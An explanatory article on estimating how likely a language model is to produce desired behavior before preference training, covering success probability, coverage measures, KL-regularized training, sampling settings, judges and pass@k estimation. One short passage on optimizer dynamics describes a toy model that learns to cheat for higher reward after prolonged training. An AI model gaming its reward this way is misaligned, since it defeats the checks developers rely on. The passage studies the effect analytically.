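# Estimating How Likely a Base Model Is to Produce Desired Behavior Before Preference Training

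## What probability is being estimated?

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, fits those probabilities to a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained towards any preferred behavior. Developers then usually apply preference training, which uses comparisons or scores of the model's responses to train it towards behavior that people want, such as solving a problem correctly or admitting ignorance.

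Preference training mostly strengthens responses that a model can already produce, so it is useful for developers to know beforehand how likely the model is to behave as desired. If the behavior is common, a few dozen samples are enough to estimate this probability. If it appears only once in a hundred thousand responses, developers can draw a very large number of samples, look at the probability the model assigns to an expert's answer, or use statistical methods for rare events. All of these methods require defining the probability first, and several possible definitions are easy to confuse.

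In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several responses to each training prompt, a program checks each one, and a weight update makes the responses that passed more probable. Some preference training works the same way, but with a reward model's scores instead of the program's check. Direct methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), use pairs of responses and make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one.

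Developers often fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which are example answers for it to imitate, before preference training. The version that preference training starts from is called the reference model, and many methods penalize the trained model for drifting away from it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuned version as the typical choice of reference model. A forecast of training should use the reference model's probability of producing the desired behavior, because that model generates the first training samples.

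The label "base" can also be misleading. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without surrounding instructions. The Qwen2.5 models always tried to answer, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base often continued the text instead. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined to their answers, which would mean these models were already partly fine-tuned.

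### From tokens to behavior

A prompt x is the text a user or developer gives the model, and a response y is the whole text the model writes in return. The model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. For a response of T tokens, the probability of the whole is the product

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

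A single pass through the model gives the probability of each token given the ones before it. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying them, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) does for 50-token passages. The product shrinks quickly with length, even when every token is likely. If each token has probability 0.9, a 50-token sequence has probability of about 0.005 and a 500-token sequence about 10⁻²³.

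Such a tiny number says little about behavior, because the desired behavior is hardly ever one exact text. A correct solution can use different words, take its steps in another order or choose another method. So the definition needs a judge: the person, program or model that decides whether a response shows the desired behavior. The success probability is then

p(x) = the sum of P(y | x) over all responses y that the judge accepts.

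The probability being estimated is the chance that one response sampled from the model is acceptable. It is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable responses, so it can be 0.5 even when no single one has a probability above 10⁻²⁰. It has to be estimated because the sum has far too many terms to write out.

Clay and colleagues studied how likely models were to produce a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates, a behavior narrow enough to measure closely. Their judge accepted any response containing the exact words. The initial success probability was about 3.5 percent for Qwen2-7B and about 0.5 percent for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For a competition mathematics problem, where many lines of reasoning can lead to the right number, they sampled 128 responses and counted the correct ones.

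### Four prompts and two averages

Success probability belongs to a single prompt, while benchmarks usually report an average over many. Consider four prompts for the same model:

| Prompt | p(x) | 1/p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2 |
| Second | 0.05 | 20 |
| Third | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Fourth | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| Mean | about 0.138 | about 25,256 |

An ordinary accuracy score estimates the mean of p(x). In this example, the first prompt contributes about nine tenths of that mean. If p(x) for the fourth prompt dropped to zero, the mean would fall by 0.0000025, too little for any benchmark to detect.

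The last column gives the average number of responses one must draw to get an acceptable one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines response coverage as the mean of this number over prompts, counting only responses with the highest possible reward. If a judge only accepts or rejects, those are the accepted responses. In the example, the fourth prompt accounts for 99 percent of the total. Raising the first prompt's success probability from 0.5 to 1 would lower response coverage by a quarter of a draw. The average success probability therefore measures how often the model succeeds now, while response coverage measures how much sampling it takes to find a success on every prompt.

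Response coverage bounds the average failure rate of best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one that scores highest. With an accept-or-reject judge, best-of-N fails on a prompt only if all N responses fail, which has probability (1 − p(x))^N. Huang and colleagues show that the average failure rate is at most response coverage divided by N. On the four prompts, this bound is at least 100 percent, and so uninformative, until N passes 25,256. The actual failure rate at N = 100 is about 48 percent, with nearly all failures on the third and fourth prompts. At N = 100,000 it is about 9 percent, against a bound of 25 percent, and all the remaining failures are on the fourth prompt.

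### Measuring against a target distribution

Other measures replace the judge with a target distribution, which gives the probability that a desired source, such as the experts who wrote a set of example answers, would produce each response. KL divergence compares two distributions by sampling responses from the first and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the first to its probability under the second.

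It matters which distribution the samples come from. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) samples from the data and measures how much less probability the model gives those samples than the data distribution does. The KL penalty that Huang and colleagues analyze is computed on samples from the model being trained and measures how far that model has moved from the base model.

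An average of logarithms can hide a minority of responses that the model serves very badly. Chen and colleagues count that minority with the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability, for a response y drawn from the target, that target(y | x) / model(y | x) ≥ N.

Cov_N is the share of target responses that the model makes at least N times less likely than the target does. Suppose the target is an expert who gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.003 and 0.00001. The ratios are 2, 100 and 10,000, so Cov_10 is 0.4, Cov_1,000 is 0.1, and Cov_100,000 is zero. The KL divergence from expert to model is about 2.7 in natural logarithms, but you can't tell from that number alone that the model almost never gives an answer the expert gives one time in ten. N corresponds to the number of samples allowed, and Chen and colleagues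 relate Cov_N to the success of best-of-N with about N samples.

A larger value of either response coverage or Cov_N means worse coverage. Much of the literature uses "coverage" in the opposite sense, where higher is better. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats coverage as the share of problems a model solves within a given number of tries, and *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) counts higher coverage as an advantage of the base model at large budgets.

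Developers usually cannot compute Cov_N. The model's probability in the ratio is easy to obtain, but the ratio also requires the probability that the expert source would have written exactly this answer. A developer who has only one expert answer per question cannot tell whether the expert would write it half the time or once in a million. Chen and colleagues point out that KL divergence from the data to the model has the same problem. The exception is when the target is itself a language model, a "teacher" whose probabilities a developer can read directly.

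Without a teacher, developers use substitutes. The most common is held-out loss, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the tokens of example answers it was not trained on. Summed over whole responses, this loss estimates an upper bound on the KL divergence. *TailSFT* (2026), a fine-tuning method meant to improve Cov_N, also lacks a teacher, so it cannot identify which responses the model already covers. Instead, it sets aside those whose loss has fallen furthest since the start of training.

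### How the setup changes the number

A model's probability of success on a question, p(x), also depends on the wording around the question, the sampling settings and the judge. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that mathematics scores vary with details as small as random seeds and hardware. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define what a model can reach relative to a stated answer format, grading rule, temperature and number of samples. They call an answer that a finite search misses "unobserved" under those conditions, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. To forecast a training run, a developer should estimate p(x) under the conditions that the run will use.

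Prompt format alone can change the estimated probability by a factor of more than 200. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a base model of about a billion parameters answered 0.08 percent of grade-school mathematics questions correctly under a prompt without worked examples, and 18.3 percent under one with three. Under the first prompt, the model wrote answer tags properly in 62.6 percent of responses, but the tags almost never contained the right answer.

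No single format suits every model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 26.5 percent with Qwen's own template, and 0.0 percent with the template used for DeepSeek-R1. Yet the DeepSeek-R1 template made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer questions at all.

Raising the temperature makes sampling more likely to pick tokens the model scores low. The software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is 10,000 times as likely at 0.5 and only 10 times as likely at 2. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen post-trained models on a multiple-choice benchmark. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six models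 lost 17 to 38 points and the other seven lost at most 10. Most of the responses behind these losses hit the length limit or never stated an answer, so p(x) also depends on the length limit.

Temperature can affect rare successes differently from the average success rate. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), raising the temperature of one RLVR-trained model from 0.7 to 1.6 cut its average success probability from 0.277 to 0.107 but raised its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 samples succeeds, from 0.406 to 0.441. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) describe a competition problem that a model solved in 2 of 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and in none at 0.9, while average accuracy barely differed between temperatures. That single case is weak evidence, because a constant success probability of 2 in 1,024 would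 still produce no successes in 1,024 samples about 13 percent of the time.

Temperature can make tokens less likely but never removes them, while cut-offs such as top-k and top-p remove tokens entirely. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) states that every other token gets probability zero and the probabilities of the kept tokens sum to 1. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p (a threshold, unrelated to p(x)). A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so a single zero makes it zero. If every acceptable response to the fourth prompt includes a token that the cut-off removes, the prompt's success probability drops from 0.00001 to 0, no amount of sampling will find a success, and response coverage becomes infinite.

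Cut-offs exclude many tokens that people would use. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written text through five open models and found that top-k with k = 50 excluded about 8 percent of the writers' tokens, and top-p at 0.95 about 4 percent. If exclusions were independent, fewer than 2 percent of 50-token human passages would contain no tokens excluded by the top-k rule. This is only a rough guide because, as Garcés Arias and colleagues caution, exclusions can be dependent.

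A cut-off can also raise p(x) by preventing the model from sampling nonsense. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, the trained model sampled at temperature 2 succeeded 0.9 percent of the time without a cut-off and 23.8 percent of the time with one that dropped every token less than a twentieth as likely as the most likely token.

The order in which temperature and the top-p cut-off are applied also matters. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), three widely used software packages apply temperature first. In those packages, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 enlarges the median top-p set from 2 tokens to about 90,000, so a cut-off that is strict at temperature 1 has almost no effect at temperature 2. La Rosa notes that another package, llama.cpp, applies the cut-off first by default.

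The estimated probability also depends on how responses are judged. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same stored outputs of a 7-billion-parameter base model and its RLVR-trained successor with several programs that extract the final answer from a response. The measured accuracy gain from training was 30.6 points with programs that checked only a designated answer box, 9.8 points with one that also accepted answers stated in the text, and 1.0 point with a third that used looser rules for reading the text. The base model had been giving correct answers outside the box, so the box-only programs greatly underestimated its probability of success. For a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, however, almost none of the gain came from answer format.

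Language-model judges tend to wrongly accept responses more often than they wrongly reject them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites one that produced 33.6 percent false positives and 16.2 percent false negatives on a mathematics benchmark. Errors of that size make the estimate for the first prompt less accurate, and they are much larger than the probabilities being estimated for the third and fourth. Even a judge that wrongly accepted only one bad response in a thousand would put the fourth prompt's success probability at about 0.001, a hundred times its true value.

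## Why does preference training depend on the starting probability?

Many preference training methods raise the reward of the model's responses while penalizing drift from the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward only approximates what people want, and a model optimized too far for it learns to exploit its flaws. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives this as one reason such training works well only from a strong starting point.

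A low starting probability changes the ideal solution of the training problem only mildly, but it makes informative data very scarce and slows down the weight updates.

### What the ideal solution allows

For each prompt, the standard objective is to maximize

(average reward of responses from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. If π could be any distribution at all, the best choice would be

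π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where R is the reward and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that DPO fits this same solution directly, while reinforcement learning approaches it by following gradients of the objective. The formula multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep their old ratio, and a response with probability zero stays at zero.

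Now suppose a judge gives reward 1 to acceptable responses and 0 to all others. The acceptable responses start with a total probability of p, and the formula multiplies all of them by e^(1/β). The others keep their total weight of 1 − p. After rescaling, the success probability is

p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

Put differently, training multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). To get from p = 0.0001 to one half, it has to multiply them by 9,999, which takes a 1/β of about 9.2. For the four prompts of the earlier example, the formula gives:

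| Prompt | p | 1/β needed to reach one half | p_new at β = 0.2 | KL cost of only successes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.7 |
| Second | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.887 | 3.0 |
| Third | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.129 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |

At β = 0.2, the fourth prompt's success probability rises 148-fold but is still negligible. The second prompt gains the most, 84 percentage points, because its starting probability is low enough to leave room for a large increase and high enough for multiplying it to have a large effect.

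The last column gives the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model for a model that never fails. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the model that achieves this minimum keeps the acceptable responses in their original proportions and drops everything else. Each acceptable response then becomes 1/p times as probable, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). For p = 0.0001, that is about 9.2 nats (units of the natural logarithm), compared with about 3.9 for a model that succeeds half the time. The divergence grows slowly as the behavior becomes rarer, increasing by only 4.6 nats when p is a hundred times smaller.

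The same β therefore produces very different success rates for different prompts and models. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate first, estimating the starting probability p from samples of the base model, and then calculating β from the two. A target of 90 percent requires a 1/β of about 4.4 if the model starts at 10 percent, and about 2.2 if it starts at 50 percent.

Developers can also change what they reward. Matrenok and colleagues derive the ideal solution for training on pass@k, where one success among k samples is enough. It has the same form as the solution for the ordinary objective, but the reward for a success is multiplied by k(1 − p_new)^(k−1). This factor is close to k when successes are rare and close to zero when they are common. With k = 8 and β = 0.2, a prompt's success probability rises from 0.0001 to about 0.21 under their equation, compared with 0.015 under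 the ordinary objective. A probability that starts at 0.5 rises only to about 0.54. Their method needs an estimate of p for every training prompt, which they get by sampling the reference model once before training.

Some RLVR methods omit the KL penalty, which amounts to setting β to zero. As Dymetman notes, every distribution that produces only successes is then equally good, including one that always gives the same correct answer. The ideal solution no longer depends on the starting probability, which can influence the result only through the data or the weight updates.

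### What finite data reveals

The ideal solution uses the reward of every possible response, whereas a developer only has judgments of the responses that somebody sampled. Suppose the data consist of pairs of responses from the reference model. A pair says something direct about the desired behavior only if one response shows it and the other does not, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Ten thousand pairs contain about 198 such pairs if p = 0.01, but only about 2 if p = 0.0001. In the second case there is a 13 percent chance that they contain none at all. The remaining pairs may still teach the model which failures read better. (RLVR compares larger groups, but a group made up entirely of failures gives it nothing to reinforce either.)

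Even the useful pairs are noisy. Most theory in this area assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response over another is a logistic function of the difference in reward. For a difference of 1, people choose the better response 73 percent of the time. Of the 198 useful pairs, about 145 would then favor the desired behavior and 53 would count against it. With only 2 useful pairs, there is almost an even chance that at least one counts against it.

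Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that training on sampled responses can fall far short of the ideal solution. Their example is a model with two possible responses, trained by online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current model in every round. For small β, they construct a reference model that gives the better response so little probability that training may never sample it. In a fixed fraction of runs, every model produced in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds stays well short of the optimum. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Yet the ideal solution at the same β multiplies the odds of a success by e^100, enough to make a behavior with a starting probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ nearly certain. Xie and colleagues note that the same argument applies to offline DPO.

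Preference training can also search beyond the responses the current model usually produces. Xie and colleagues add a bonus to DPO that pushes the model away from the reference model's usual responses. They prove that, with this bonus, the number of comparisons needed does not depend on how well the reference model covers good responses. This works if judgments of sampled responses help predict which unsampled responses are good.

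Even when preference training needs few comparisons, it may still need many samples from the model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage by the largest factor by which the ideal solution raises any response's probability. They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that accesses the model only through sampling must draw roughly as many samples as this factor or e^(1/β), whichever is smaller. For a behavior whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, the factor is 5,000. The proof assumes a simplified model whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, so it doesn't predict how many samples a particular training run will need.

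### On-policy and offline training

On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually works this way, scoring the responses with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. Offline methods such as standard DPO use a fixed set of response pairs, which may come from the reference model, another model or human writers.

In on-policy training, a behavior with a low starting probability is missing from the data until the model happens to produce it. Updates can then make it more common in later samples. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze this feedback for on-policy DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They find that the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε grows as ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² for any offline learner whose pairs come from the reference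 model. For ε = 0.01, those factors are about 5 and 10,000. Both multiply a constant that is larger when coverage is worse, and each on-policy batch has to be large enough for that constant. The result is therefore consistent with the failure that Xie and colleagues describe, in which the model never produces the first successes.

With offline pairs, preference training depends on how often the source of the pairs shows the behavior. Pairs from the reference model have the same shortage of examples as on-policy data, and the shortage persists because the data are fixed. Kim and colleagues say that if the pairs come from a different model, that model's coverage matters instead of the reference model's. If an expert demonstrates the behavior in every preferred response, there is no shortage.

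A low starting probability then causes a different problem, which is visible in DPO's loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻:

−ln σ( β·ln[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β·ln[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function. The loss depends only on how much each probability has changed relative to the reference model. If training makes a type of answer 1,000 times as likely, the loss improves equally whether the probability went from 0.0005 to 0.5 or from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. In the second case, the trained model still gives that type of answer only once in 100,000 responses.

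The loss also leaves responses outside the data unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the pairs only compare A with B. A model with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, because A is twice as likely as B in both. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this problem remains even with infinitely many pairs. An on-policy KL penalty would penalize the second model, because most of its samples would be C and would show how far it had drifted.

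Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalize this difference in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO is guaranteed to reach the best model only if the reference model covers every response that any model might favor. RLHF only needs coverage of models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Taken literally, DPO's condition is unrealistic for long texts, because if a single 500-token response has probability 10⁻²³, the coverage constant is at least 10²³. In practice, a network generalizes from the responses it has seen. Song and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response. If both are mediocre, the probability can move to a better response that is not in the data, but without the right generalization it can just as well move to a worse one. They also found that DPO with an added on-policy KL penalty beat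 plain DPO on a summarization task while staying closer to the reference model.

Coverage is not always enough. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which DPO, even with unlimited data, can raise or lower the average reward depending on how often each pair of responses appears. This happens because the model is too restricted to represent the ideal solution. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove that RLHF and DPO do equally well if the data are unlimited and both the reward model and the language model can represent the truth. With limited data, RLHF can do better even when both models can represent the truth. If only a few of many features affect the reward, a reward model can exploit this to learn from far fewer comparisons than DPO needs.

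### What the optimizer finds

Even with exact knowledge of the rewards, training has to reach the solution through small weight updates, and their size also depends on the starting probability. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, each possible action has an adjustable score. An update changes that score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. If a behavior has probability p and reward 1, and everything else gets 0, this product is p(1 − p). The product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001, so the first updates are about 2,500 times smaller at the lower probability.

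With only two actions and exact gradients, the training time to reach a probability of one half is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability, so a start at 0.0001 takes about 93 times as long as a start at 0.01. Some RLVR methods reduce this gap by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for accept-or-reject rewards, where p is the current probability. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that the gradient then scales with that standard deviation. The ratio of training times falls to about 10. However, real runs estimate the gradient from a few samples, and no rescaling helps when all of them fail.

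*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient vanishes for language models in general, not just toy models, as the variance of the rewards (including the KL penalty) approaches zero, whether the rewards are all high or all low. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that idealized updates with GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm that compares responses within a group, settle at a higher success probability than the reference model's.

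Weight updates can also favor a different mix of successes than the ideal solution would. Geodesic's model includes two actions with equal rewards, one of which starts out more likely. The ideal solution would preserve the ratio between their probabilities, but exact gradient updates keep increasing it in favor of the more likely action. A high starting probability can also temporarily outweigh a lower reward. In another version of the model, honest work earns 0.8 on average and cheating earns 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first and switches to cheating only after prolonged training.

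The result also depends on what the network can represent. Dymetman trained a tiny model on three-token sequences, with a reward for ending on the same token as the start. The model conditioned only on the previous token, so it could not reproduce the ideal mix of nine acceptable sequences. At 1/β = 10, it put 97 percent of its probability on one of them. It succeeded almost every time but rarely produced the other eight, although the same model could have come much closer to the ideal mix with a higher failure rate.

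## What does repeated sampling measure?

The most direct way to estimate p(x) is to sample many responses to the same prompt and count how many the judge accepts. If c of n responses succeed, c/n is an unbiased estimate of p(x). Researchers often use these counts to estimate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses succeeds, because plain accuracy is uninformative about prompts on which the model rarely succeeds.

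As with best-of-N, all k responses fail with probability (1 − p(x))^k if they are independent. Subtracting this from 1 and averaging over prompts gives

pass@k = E[1 − (1 − p(x))^k].

At k = 1, pass@k is ordinary accuracy. To forecast training, a natural choice of k is the group size. With groups of eight, pass@8 is the expected share of groups that contain at least one success when training begins.

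The measure, pass@k, comes from code generation. Researchers used to score a generated program by how closely its text matched a reference solution, even though different programs can do the same thing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead ran each program against unit tests (small automatic checks of its output) and adopted pass@k from earlier work on translating pseudocode into code. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8 percent of 164 hand-written Python problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100.

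These scores assume a way to recognize a correct response among the k. A version of Codex with further fine-tuning produced at least one correct program within 100 samples on 77.5 percent of problems. When the researchers instead picked the sample with the highest average token log-probability, without running the tests, that sample was correct on 44.5 percent.

### Estimating pass@k from a finite sample

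A simple way to estimate pass@k is to draw k responses per prompt and record whether any succeeded. Each prompt then contributes either 0 or 1, which makes the average noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues draw a larger number n of responses (200 in their study), count the c successes, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses, chosen from the n, that contain no success.

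Suppose 3 of 200 responses succeed. For k = 10, the fraction reduces to (190 × 189 × 188) / (200 × 199 × 198), or about 0.857, so the estimate is about 0.143. Putting c/n = 0.015 directly into the pass@k formula gives 1 − 0.985^10, or about 0.140.

Direct substitution underestimates pass@k on average because pass@k rises more and more slowly as p(x) increases. Although c/n is right on average, counts that are too low reduce the estimate more than counts that are too high raise it. Two successes instead of three would lower the estimate by 0.045, while four would raise it by only 0.043. The average shortfall is about 0.003 here, but it grows with k. If the true p(x) is 0.015, the true pass@100 is about 0.78, while substituting c/n from 200 samples gives about 0.70 on average. The shortfall also shrinks as n grows, so a model can get a higher estimate simply because someone sampled it more.

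For a single prompt, random error is much larger than this bias. Three successes in 200 samples give a 95 percent confidence interval for p(x) of about 0.3 to 4.3 percent, which corresponds to a pass@10 of about 3 to 36 percent. Averaging over many prompts reduces the random error but leaves the bias, so the unbiased formula matters for benchmarks. The formula requires at least k samples per prompt. With fewer, researchers have to extrapolate, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*.

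The uncertainty also depends on which prompts the score is meant to describe. Suppose a developer samples 100 responses to each of the four prompts in the running example. The standard error of the estimated pass@1 is about 0.014 if only those four prompts matter, but about 0.12 if they represent a larger population, because another four prompts could be much easier or harder. Ye (2026) separates these two targets in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. The usual interval pools all responses as if they shared one success probability. In a study of code evaluation that Ye cites, this interval was about twice as wide as necessary for the same problems and about half as wide as necessary for new ones.

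### What the average hides

For the four prompts of the running example, the chance of at least one success grows as follows:

| Prompt | p(x) | k = 1 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 1.000 |
| Fourth | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| Mean (pass@k) | | 0.138 | 0.523 | 0.774 |

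Two of the prompts almost always yield a success within 100 samples and the other two usually don't, so the mean of 0.523 at k = 100 doesn't describe any of them. The second prompt accounts for most of the rise between k = 1 and k = 100, and the third for about nine tenths of the rise between k = 100 and k = 10,000. In general, pass@k is most sensitive to relative changes in p(x) when p(x) is around 1/k, because prompts far above that level already count as solved and prompts far below it contribute almost nothing.

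The whole curve therefore gives more information than a single point on it. A model with p(x) = 0.138 on all four prompts would have the same pass@1 as this one, but its pass@100 would be practically 1. Pass@100 is also close to 1 whether p(x) is 0.05 or 0.5, but in training with groups of eight samples, about 34 percent of groups contain a success in the first case and 99.6 percent in the second.

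Some published pass@k curves use the best sampling temperature at each k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A curve made this way combines several output distributions, so it doesn't correspond to any single set of success probabilities, whereas a training run normally samples from one distribution.

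### What zero successes show

If none of n samples succeeds, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on p(x) is roughly 3/n. After 256 samples with no success, p(x) could therefore still be as high as about 1.2 percent. At the same confidence level, ruling out a probability of 0.001 takes about 3,000 samples without a success, and ruling out 0.00001 takes about 300,000.

With 256 samples, the third prompt would show no success 77 percent of the time and the fourth 99.7 percent of the time. They would usually look identical, although the third is a hundred times as likely to succeed. This problem affects response coverage, the mean of 1/p(x), the most, because a single prompt with no observed successes makes the estimate infinite if c/n replaces p(x).

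Developers often screen training prompts with far fewer samples. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) samples eight base-model responses per prompt and checks whether at least one is correct. If p(x) is 0.01, all eight fail 92.3 percent of the time, and even at 0.10 the figure is 43 percent. Zhou calls the check a noisy screen and uses it to decide whether to train on a prompt normally or keep the model close to its starting distribution on that prompt.

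Larger samples narrow the range of possible values for p(x) but still leave some uncertainty. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) analyzes published results for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 140 programming-contest problems, with 10,000 samples for each. The model never solved 87 of them, and for each of those, p(x) could be anywhere from zero to about 0.0003. Treating p(x) as zero for these problems gives an estimated pass@1,000 of 28.7 percent. A standard correction, which adds half a success and half a failure to every problem's count, raises the estimate to 32.2 percent.

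The same gap affects claims about which problems a model can "ever" solve. Ye shows that success counts give only a lower bound on the share of such problems. The share solved at least once is a safe minimum, but the upper bound stays close to 100 percent even when some problems remain unsolved, because each of those might have a tiny positive p(x). The common way of computing error bars substitutes c/n for p(x) and then resamples the problems. In Ye's simulations, which covered several such quantities, the resulting intervals missed the true value too often in 41 of 135 settings.

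### Guesses, flawed reasoning and unfinished answers

Drawing many samples gives a model many chances to guess. If a question has 30 possible answers, a random guess is right with probability 1/30, which gives a pass@100 of about 97 percent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they started training from, reached a pass@k of 100 percent on this set within 8,192 samples.

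Guessing can still succeed when the range of possible answers is wider, but it takes more samples. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are integers from 0 to 999. Uniform guessing would succeed once in a thousand tries on average, as often as the model does on the third prompt, and would reach a pass@1,024 of about 64 percent. Before treating a success probability of 0.001 as a sign of ability, a developer has to know how often guessing would succeed.

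Flawed reasoning can also lead to the right answer. Suppose 1 percent of responses use sound reasoning and 90 percent of those reach the right answer, while 5 percent of the others reach it anyway. The measured success probability is then about 5.9 percent, but only 0.9 percent of responses are both sound and correct. With 64 samples, the chance of getting at least one right answer is about 98 percent, but the chance of getting at least one right answer with sound reasoning is about 44 percent.

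Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to remove such cases in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their metric, CoT-Pass@k, counts a response only if its answer is correct and a language-model judge approves its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. On two years of AIME problems, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RLVR-trained version on ordinary pass@k as k grew, but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@k up to k = 1,024. The researchers also checked base-model responses by hand and found many that reached correct answers through flawed reasoning.

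The size of that gap depends on the judge. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three judges, including the one Wen and colleagues used, on 720 correct solutions. When they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning, the judges' acceptance rates barely changed, going from 93, 98 and 90 percent to 93, 98 and 92 percent. When they changed only the final answer, Wen and colleagues' judge still accepted 71 percent of the solutions. The judges may catch cruder mistakes than these small edits, but the results give little reason to trust CoT-Pass@k as a measure of sound reasoning.

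The extra check made less difference for newer models. It lowered pass@64 by 19.7 points on average for Qwen2.5 models but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models.

Whether to count a correct answer reached by luck or bad reasoning depends on what the developer wants to forecast. If the training program checks only final answers, it will reward these responses too, so the answer-only p(x) correctly predicts how often rewards will appear. But it overstates how often the model will produce good reasoning that training can reinforce.

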